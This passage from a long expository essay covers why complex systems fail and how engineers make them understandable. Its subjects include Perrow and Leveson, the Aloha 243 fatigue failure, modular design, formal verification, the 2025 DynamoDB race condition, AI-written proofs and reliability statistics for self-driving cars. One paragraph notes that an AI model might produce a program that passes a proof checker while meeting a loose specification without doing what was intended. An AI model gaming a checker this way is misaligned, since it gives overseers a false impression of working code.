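Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow identified the right dangers but gave up too early. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues objected that he considered only one main remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts and backup systems. They agree with him that redundancy makes a system more complex and can itself cause accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant,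 and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one.

Leveson and colleagues also reject the assumption that accidents begin with something breaking. In 1999, the uncrewed Mars Polar Lander was descending towards Mars when its legs unfolded, briefly causing false signals in the leg sensors, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signals as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines had all done what their specifications required.

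According to Leveson, the system lacked an effective constraint on how its parts worked together: the engines must not stop until the craft is on the ground. Analysts should start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which constraints would prevent them, and then look for ways people or machines could violate those constraints. Violations often occur when the person or machine controlling a process has an incorrect model of its state. Analysts don't have to foresee every sequence of events. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

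This reply works well for Three Mile Island. The misleading light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. Without knowing anything about a blocked water filter, an analyst could have asked what would happen if the operators thought the open valve was shut. The full chain of events may have been a freak, but the dangerous part had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage.

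Perrow's classification of industries has problems too. Leveson and colleagues note that he put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have rated the complexity and coupling of some systems by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a design. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

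Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dulac and colleagues accept that people usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, and claim only that people can prevent whole classes of accident. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who thought everything could be foreseen. Naming a missing constraint is also easier after a crash than before one.

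The US Navy's programme for keeping its submarines watertight is encouraging evidence for the method. According to Leveson and colleagues, the navy had lost no submarine to hull failure in the programme's 45 years. But they stress that the programme concentrates on one hazard and faces no commercial competition, so it may not be easy to copy.

### Beliefs that turn out to be false

Downer, a sociologist, thinks Perrow overlooked another kind of unavoidable accident. Perrow assumed that sufficiently careful engineers could prevent any straightforward failure of a single part. Downer replies that engineers have to rely on beliefs about materials, loads and surroundings, and that some of these beliefs are false even though the evidence supports them. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because a technical assumption that was reasonable at the time turns out to be wrong. His main example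 is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 left Hilo, in Hawaii, for Honolulu with 95 people on board. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. First-class passengers were left strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots, who could not talk to air traffic control over the noise of the wind, landed on Maui. One passenger said afterwards that she had seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded, but had not mentioned it to the crew.

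The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, many of them short hops between islands. Each flight stretches the skin of a pressurised cabin a little, and repeated stretching can cause fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal. *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account of the accident, describes what went wrong. On its early 737s, Boeing overlapped sheets of skin by about three inches and fastened them with glue and three rows of rivets. The engineers intended the glue to carry the load, but workers had to keep it very cold until they used it. If it warmed up too soon or gathered condensation, it stuck badly or not at all.

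Moisture got into the gaps, corroded the metal and loosened more of the joint, so the rivets had to carry the load instead. The rivet holes left a sharp edge in the thin upper sheet, where stress built up. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes, then suddenly joined into one long crack.

Boeing's engineers designed the fuselage to survive a crack 40 inches long. They divided the skin into panels about ten inches square with reinforcing strips called tear straps. They expected any tear to turn when it reached a strap, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out safely. When they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half of a fuselage section 150,000 times, to represent twice the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks.

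These serious tests left out conditions that turned out to matter. The blades made a single hole rather than a row of tiny cracks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, that the test section's good original glue was probably why it did not crack. The section also had not spent 19 years in warm, salty air. On the aircraft that failed, some of the tear straps may also have come unglued.

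Downer argues that care alone can't remove this problem. In another paper, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he points out that testers can control only a limited number of factors, but an unlimited number might matter, so they need a theory to decide which to include. If the false belief that misled the designers also shapes the test, a flawed product may pass.

Downer thinks epistemic accidents are more likely to recur than normal ones. In Downer's view, the exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never happen again, but other 737s would have failed the way Aloha's did if investigators had not found the cause. Because the same failure can recur, engineers can learn a lot from an epistemic accident. After Aloha, the FAA issued about 100 directives on this kind of cracking, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and in 1998 maintenance workers found a hidden 20-inch crack in a Boeing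 727 before it caused a disaster. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents with new materials and designs, because engineers have less experience with them.

The trouble with the Aloha example is that people already knew a good deal about the danger. The FAA and NTSB accounts give this history:

- In 1970 airlines began to report corrosion in the joints.
- In 1972 Boeing stopped using the joint in new aircraft and told airlines to inspect the old ones for corrosion.
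- In 1974 it revised its advice and warned that flying for long with unglued joints would cause fatigue cracks.
- In 1984 Aloha itself reported such cracking.
- In August 1987 Boeing issued an alert that called for inspections of all the joints, but the FAA made inspection compulsory for only some of them.
- In October 1987 Boeing found cracks at many neighbouring rivets in a continuing fatigue test.
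- In November 1987 Boeing inspected Aloha's fleet, at the airline's request, and found that its most heavily used 737s had deteriorated.

Boeing's alert covered the joint that failed, but the FAA's order did not. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its aircraft. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) notes that less than a year before the accident, a specialist named Swift had discussed the dangers of cracks at many sites. The NTSB voted four to one to put the main blame on Aloha's maintenance, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. The board also said that failures at the FAA and Boeing had contributed.

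So Aloha is at best a mixed case. The belief that the skin would flap open safely was false, though reasonable when Boeing designed the aircraft. But by 1988 people in several organisations together knew enough to have prevented the accident. Downer accepts that readers may classify it differently, and says his argument doesn't depend on this case. He argues that since some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the most rigorous beliefs are uncertain, epistemic accidents must exist. This doesn't quite follow, because every false belief that has caused an accident might have been a careless one. His conclusion is very probably true, but it needs cases to support it.

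The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, may be a better case. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Wanhill and colleagues explain that the skin probably bent in a way that greatly increased the stress near the windows and hatches, which designers' calculations at the time would not have included. After the crashes, investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly. The cabin had already been through 1,231 cycles in service and failed after another 1,825. The ground test revealed a problem that the calculations had missed, so testing can sometimes expose a false belief about a design before deployment.

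### Limits of principle, cost and knowledge

Path explosion is a practical limit on computing time. Faster computers help little, because doubling a computer's speed allows for only one more branch, but a good argument that covers many paths at once can get around the limit. Undecidability is a limit in principle for programs in general, though designers can avoid it by restricting what they write. Irreducibility, where it holds, is also a limit in principle, but it rules out only shortcuts. Sensitive dependence is close to a limit in principle for physical systems, because nobody can measure a starting state with perfect accuracy.

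Engineers miss dangerous interactions partly because checking for them takes a lot of work and partly because present knowledge is limited. It would have taken little effort to check what the light at Three Mile Island really showed, but a great deal to do the same for everything in the plant. Limited knowledge also leaves engineers with some false beliefs. They can correct any particular one, but if Downer is right, they will always hold others.

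Arbesman claims that technologies become incomprehensible whatever we do. Only a limit in principle could justify that claim, and these limits are too narrow to do so. They also give no reason to wait for release, because a team can run an irreducible program before anyone else uses it, and years of service can't show that a program will never stop. Rare combinations of events and false beliefs about the world are better reasons to keep learning after deployment, because real use creates conditions that nobody thought to test.

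## Designing systems so that people can understand them

How hard a system is to understand depends partly on how its designers divide it up. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the value of dividing a system well with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep telephoning. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

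Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Tempus has to add 1,000 pieces without a call, and his chance of doing so on any one attempt is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043

or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to build 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each has only ten pieces, so he succeeds at about 90% of his attempts. If p is the chance of a call, the average number of pieces a watchmaker handles before he gets n together in a row is

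((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

On average, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million pieces to finish one watch. Hora has to add 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 per watch. At five seconds a piece, Hora takes about an hour and forty minutes and Tempus takes 134 days without sleep, about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000 because he counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts. That is the average loss from an interruption, but most attempts succeed and use ten. If the phone never rang, Hora would be slightly slower than Tempus, because he would have to add 1,110 pieces instead of 1,000.

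### Strong links inside, weak links between

The story is about how quickly someone can build a complex thing, and Simon used it mainly to explain why evolution produces organisms with organs and cells. His idea of near-decomposability is more relevant to understanding. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, and parts interact strongly within a group but weakly across groups.

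Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after a few hours those in the same room will be about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. So in the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run only the average temperature of each neighbouring room affects it. After the first few hours, an engineer needs only one thermometer per room.

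A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and in the worst case every pair interacts in a way that matters. If the parts are grouped in tens like Hora's, and each unit affects the others only as a whole, there are 111 groups with 45 pairs each. The total is then 4,995 pairs, a hundredth as many. Simon also imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Engineers likewise need far fewer tests when they can test each part of a system separately.

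Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of the systems one could imagine. He admitted that this might be partly an illusion. If there are important systems without such a structure, people may fail to notice or understand them, because the calculations would be too much for human memory. Engineers are in a better position than naturalists here, since they can choose to build systems that divide well. (Training doesn't automatically divide a neural network in this way, though some researchers try to make it do so.)

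### Hiding decisions

How designers divide a system into parts affects how easily people can understand it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas compared two ways of dividing one small program. The program takes a list of titles and makes an alphabetical index in which each title appears once for every word in it, rotated to start with that word. For example, "War and Peace" appears as "War and Peace", "and Peace War" and "Peace War and".

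The obvious way to divide the program is by the steps of the work, with one module to read the titles, another to rotate them, another to sort them and another to print them. All of these modules depend on how the computer stores the titles in memory. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on this, and the others call it to get what they need, such as the third letter of the second word of title five. Similarly, only one other module depends on how the program represents the rotated titles. Parnas then asked which modules a programmer would have to alter if various decisions changed.

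| Decision that changes | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Keeping all the titles in memory at once | Every module | Storage module |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Storage module |
| Storing an index of the rotations, not the rotated titles themselves | Rotating, sorting and printing modules | Rotating module |

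Parnas's principle, which he called information hiding, is that designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each one a module that hides it from the others. He thought the first version would "only be comprehensible as a whole", while someone could understand the second a module at a time. He presented this as his subjective judgment. A program designed this way can run more slowly because its modules spend time calling one another.

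The method also relies on designers to guess which decisions will change and to put everything that matters into the interface, the short description that other modules rely on. The legs of Mars Polar Lander, for example, sent brief false landing signals as they unfolded. An interface that described the signal only as meaning "the craft has landed" would have omitted these false signals, which the engine software needed to account for.

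Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that programmers should restrict themselves to "intellectually manageable programs". He said that with suitable abstractions, the effort of understanding a program need only grow in proportion to its length, rather than with the square of its length. The effort would grow with the square if every part could affect every other, because doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. His evidence was his own experience rather than measurements.

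Dijkstra had earlier objected to the "go to" instruction, which lets a program jump to any other point in its text. He argued that people are good at grasping fixed relationships but bad at picturing processes that unfold over time, so the text of a program should follow the course of its execution as closely as possible. He also wanted programmers to develop a program together with an argument that it was correct, because testing could reveal bugs but not prove that there were none.

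These methods weaken Arbesman's case, but they don't remove essential complexity. A well-divided calendar program still needs all the rules about leap years and time zones, although a reader may need to look at only one module to find them.

### How a proof about a program works

Formal verification takes Dijkstra's proposal further by having a computer check the argument. For example, a computer could check the argument for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The program stores the first number, then goes through the others and replaces the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one.

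An engineer begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. In this case, it requires that no number in the list be larger than the answer and that the answer be in the list. Without the second requirement, a program that always answered "a trillion" would be correct for every list of smaller numbers.

The engineer also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The proof then shows that after the program has looked at k numbers, the remembered number is the largest of those k. This is true when k is 1. If it is true for k, it is still true after the program looks at the next number, so it is true at the end of a list of any length. A program called a proof assistant checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

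This short argument covers more lists than anyone could test. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof is about one particular program.

The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported proving that its 8,700 lines of C code did only what the specification allowed. They had designed the kernel to make the proof easier, for example by preventing most interruptions while it was working, which left fewer possible orders of events to consider.

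The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, although nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The kernel itself had taken about two person-years. At the same effort per line of C, proving a program of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years. Testing had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

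Klein's team had to assume that the hardware worked as they described it, and that the compiler, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. A later project checked the compiled program against the C code, which largely removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still relied on the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they had no permission to read. The flaw did not make any step of the proof wrong, but seL4's developers had to add a defence to the version for those processors.

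Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, led the development of CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. It comes with a proof that the translated program does only what the original allows. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years of work.

### Where verified software still fails

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that should give the same result with any correct compiler. They ran the programs through several compilers and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid programs.

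Yang's team at first found errors in CompCert too. Some were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Another arose because CompCert could produce a number too large for the 16 bits that an instruction had for it. The formal description of the processor left out that limit, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one. But the team found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, even after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle stages.

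Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found much the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

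The same thing has happened with hardware. *Industrial Use of TLA+* describes an Intel project in which engineers formally verified some areas of a chip. Only one bug in the chip's internal organisation reached the finished silicon from those areas, and it got through after the engineers accepted an unfounded claim that one piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

The verified parts had fewer bugs, and the bugs that remained were in places a tester could list in advance, so verification does more than move bugs around. Fonseca's team built a toolkit that focused on those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

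### Amazon's models and its outage

Few companies can spend 20 person-years on proving 8,700 lines of code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has mostly used a cheaper method called model checking. Engineers write a short mathematical description of a design, and a computer explores every state that a small version of it can reach. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) describe how they did this in TLA+, a language for specifying systems:

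1. They state what must never happen, such as losing committed data, and what must eventually happen, such as a reply to every request.
2. They describe the design in the abstract, along with what it relies on in its surroundings.
3. They add the events that could disturb it, including network errors, crashes and actions by human operators.
4. The model checker looks for any sequence of these events that breaks one of the requirements.

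Tim Rath used this method on the part of the database DynamoDB that keeps copies of customers' data. He had already tested the system with simulated network faults, run it for long periods under heavy load and written informal proofs, which had exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found three more bugs, at least one of which could have caused data loss. Reaching them took sequences of up to 35 steps.

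The models also help engineers understand their systems. Newcombe and colleagues compare a checkable design to a spreadsheet, because an engineer can change it and see the effects. According to slides from AWS (2023), a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models.

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB nevertheless became unreachable in AWS's northern Virginia region for nearly three hours, and the wider disruption lasted more than 14. The fault was in the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the planner writes plans that say which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the enactor, put the plans into effect from separate locations, so that the work can continue if one of them fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong:

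1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor installed one of them.
3. The second enactor began to clean up plans much older than its own.
4. The first enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, installed its old plan over the new one.
5. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

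Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process reaches a certain point first. It had been in the system unnoticed. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, said in a talk that the team had formal models of many other things but not of this part of DynamoDB (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript). The team built a model after the outage and found that the original design was correct, but the code had departed from it in small details over the years. Howard said that even a model made at the beginning wouldn't necessarily have helped prevent the outage.

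Outsiders also modelled the fault from AWS's published account. Younas (2025) reproduced the race with the Spin model checker, and acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a TLA+ version that started as ChatGPT's translation of his model. In the translation, an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step, so the race could not occur until the modeller split the work into three steps. A model of the right component could therefore have missed the fault if its author had assumed that nothing could happen between the check and the update.

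### Cheaper proofs

Proofs have been expensive mainly because experts had to write them. An AI model can now write many of them, and the model doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof assistant rejects invalid proofs.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Most of these programs were short, so the figures don't show how much work a kernel like seL4 would take today. The success rates are also probably out of date, because AI models have improved a great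 deal since then.

AI has also made it easier to model designs. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai named the steep learning curve as one of the main obstacles to formal methods, and expected AI assistants to help. After the October outage, Howard's team used Amazon's assistant to write their TLA+ model, and they fixed the race and validated the fix within two days. Rath had needed a couple of weeks for his specification, but he was modeling a different system and learning the language at the same time.

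The assistant then compared the model with the code that had been running on the day. Some differences were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. Howard considered this comparison more important than the model itself, because customers use the code. The team still had to judge which differences mattered.

If proofs become easy to produce, more of the remaining work will be in getting the specification right. An AI model that looks for any program the checker will accept may find one that meets the specification without doing what was intended, like a program that always answers "a trillion". Somebody has to notice that the specification allows this, which can take a lot of reading. The abstract specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code.

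### Checked but not understood

A proof assistant can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. In 2026 the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced authors who might not understand their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expected that such authors could not explain their results well, or say why they had studied the question and what to try next.

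The committee therefore requires a video for each paper in the 2027 conference. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute talk in which a visible human author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665.

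The committee argues that the conference is a place for researchers to meet and learn from each other, as well as a way to collect true theorems. If it only collected theorems, the policy would make little sense, because a theorem is just as true if its author can't explain it. The committee's idea of understanding is close to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program, which includes being able to answer questions about it. But a recorded talk doesn't test whether an author can answer questions, since reviewers can't interrupt it, and the author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI model.

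People can also come to understand a proof after it appears. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, an expert in the area, had studied the proof closely with several colleagues and an OpenAI model. He thought she probably understood it as well as anyone, and she was giving whiteboard talks about it.

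In software, the difference between checking a program and understanding it matters most when someone wants to change it. A valid proof lets people rely on the program for whatever the specification covers, even if they have never read the proof. If they change a line, they can rerun the checker to see whether the old proof still works. If it doesn't, they may not know whether the change was wrong or the proof just needs repair. The checker also can't establish whether the specification still describes what the program should do.

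Engineers can come to understand a system better by writing a specification of it. Slides by Brooker (2024) quote AWS engineers who wrote specifications of their protocols partly "to check that we understand them deeply". As with the programming that Weizenbaum described, engineers may lose some, but not necessarily all, of this benefit if AI does the writing. The modeller who corrected ChatGPT's version of the October race found that he learned more from doing so than from reading AWS's description.

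### What the proofs leave open

A good modular design lets engineers reason about one part without knowing how the others work inside, as long as the interfaces describe everything that matters. A proof guarantees that a property holds in every case the model covers, even when there are too many to test. Neither modular design nor proof can show that the specification describes what people want, that the hardware and users behave as modeled, or that the code in use is the code someone checked.

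Some behaviour is also hard to specify. Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to predict slowdowns that make themselves worse, such as when customers' computers repeat their requests to a slow server and so add to its work. Something similar prolonged the October outage. After engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses, the system that manages AWS's rented servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of machines. This took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and the repeated attempts lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers restored the system by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines.

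Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulation to study such problems, but that the tools are at an early stage. AWS also has a tool, PObserve, that checks the logs of a running system against its specification, both in tests and after release. This could reveal the kind of drift that Howard's team found, but only if the component has a specification and the logs record an event that violates it.

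Much of this observation can happen before deployment. Yang's and Fonseca's teams found their bugs by testing and reading code, without waiting for users to encounter them. The AWS race condition occurred only when one enactor fell much further behind than the engineers had considered. A test that deliberately delayed an enactor might well have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to make the delay that long.

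## How much testing and service experience can prove

As Dijkstra said, tests can't prove a program has no bugs, but they can show that its failure rate is below a certain level. If a machine has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it almost certainly doesn't fail every ten hours on average, though it might well fail every 2,000. Engineers who want to claim a very low failure rate therefore need a very long test.

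### How long a test has to be

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. Its chance of getting through T hours without failing is

e^(−rT)

To support a claim that the rate is below r, engineers need a run so long that a machine with rate r would probably have failed during it. For 95% confidence, such a machine should have only a 5% chance of passing. If c is the level of confidence, then e^(−rT) = 1 − c, and so

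T = −ln(1 − c) / r

At 95% confidence the numerator is very close to 3, so the test must run without failure for about three times the average time between failures that the engineers want to claim.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
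| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row is the standard that aviation regulators commonly set for an aircraft's critical systems. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives its test time as over 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. That is shorter than the time in the table, but both tests are too long to run. A system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of lasting that long, so passing the shorter test gives only 63% confidence that a system meets the standard.

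### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would have to average ten billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

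Testers can run some systems faster than real time by skipping the idle periods between inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in about 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle periods to skip.

Testers can also try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. A program fails less often as they remove bugs, and a reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of repair and on fewer than 0.1% at the sixth. The fitted curve implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the remaining bugs would be the ones that rarely cause failures, and at ten inputs a second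 the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred.

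Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who disagreed with Perrow, had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that two versions may seem independent in a long test and still fail together too often. If they failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, yet that rate is a hundred times too high for a system that should fail no more than once in a billion hours. To rule out such joint failures, testers would need a test about as long as the direct test of the system's reliability that they were trying to avoid.

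### What other evidence can add

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took up the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, t hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of s further hours is

t / (t + s)

If a perfect 1,000-hour test is the only evidence, the chance of a billion more perfect hours is about one in a million. An engineer who finishes the test confident of those billion hours must have been nearly as confident before it began, for other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered such reasons, including good development methods, experience with similar products and calculations about how a system tolerates faults. They thought engineers could combine these with testing to support stronger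 claims, but not the claim that complex software would fail only once in a billion hours.

A proof or a careful inspection gives a different kind of evidence, because it bears on whether a program has any dangerous faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, worked out how this relates to a failure rate. Let p be the chance that the program has no such faults, and f its chance of failing on each use if it does have them. Its chance of getting through T uses is then

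p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^T

If 400 airliners of one type each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, the fleet will make 3.6 million flights. Even if engineers could show that a critical program fails on only one flight in ten million, the fleet would still have a 30% chance of at least one failure. But if they had good reason to think the program was 90% likely to be free of dangerous faults, the chance of failure would be at most 10%, however long the fleet flew.

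Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim is plausible for very simple programs, or when there is a formal proof that a program can't fail in one particular way. But to estimate the probability that the claim is true, engineers would need to know how often similar programs had turned out to be faultless, and hardly anyone collected those figures. Yang's and Fonseca's teams made a small start by testing verified compilers and distributed systems. Bertolino and Strigini also see a use for short tests, even on very carefully checked software. The Ariane 5 rocket went into service in 1996 with a guidance system defect that was certain to destroy it, and one realistic test would have revealed the defect.

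For some critical systems, testing is enough to show that they are reliable. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of an emergency shut-down system that a nuclear plant needs twice a year for 30 years. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, it has a 94% chance of working all 60 times. Testers can support that failure rate with about 3,000 successful trials.

### Self-driving cars

The formula also works with miles in place of hours. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their answer as 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half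 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Smaller improvements take much longer to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44. Over fewer miles, the difference could easily be luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

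Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now gone almost exactly that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Since Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million by the end of March, the cars probably passed 275 million in early July. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

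| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles also found a lower crash rate, though by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts 64 crashes in those miles that were serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The exception was Austin, where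 the cars had a higher rate than people, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study's data ended in 2024, and Waymo's own more recent figures for Austin show 84% fewer crashes with injuries.

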